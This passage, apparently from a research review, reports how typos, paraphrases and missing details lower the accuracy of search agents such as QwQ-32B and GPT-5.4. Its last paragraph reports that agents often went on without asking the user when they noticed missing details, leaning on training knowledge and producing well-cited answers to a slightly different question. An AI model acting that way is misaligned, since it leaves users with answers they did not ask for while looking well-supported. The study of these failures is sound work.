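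Misspellings lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA about as much with the dense retriever Contriever as with BM25. With Contriever, accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.8 percent.

All the models in this study are much weaker than GPT-5.5. A stronger model may correct a typo before its first search and abandon a bad lead sooner. But neither Pi-Serini nor *Question's Gambit* tested reworded questions, so they don't show how much accuracy a frontier model with BM25 would lose to paraphrases, typos or adversarial questions.

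Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a newer model in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They gave research questions to GPT-5.4 and two open agents, all using web search instead of BM25. They removed details such as the time period or replaced technical terms with everyday ones, for example "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". These edits make a question less specific as well as changing its words, but they are realistic. When three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks, their first query lacked a precise term in 37 percent of the cases where they later added information.

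Leaving even one kind of detail out of a question significantly reduced how well the answers met the needs expressed in the full version. The agents searched more broadly and found more new documents, but they made no greater use of what they had read when writing the next query. They relied less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training. Citations were no less accurate than with the full question, so a user could receive a well-supported answer to a slightly different question. Even when the agents noticed that something was missing, they often continued without asking the user.
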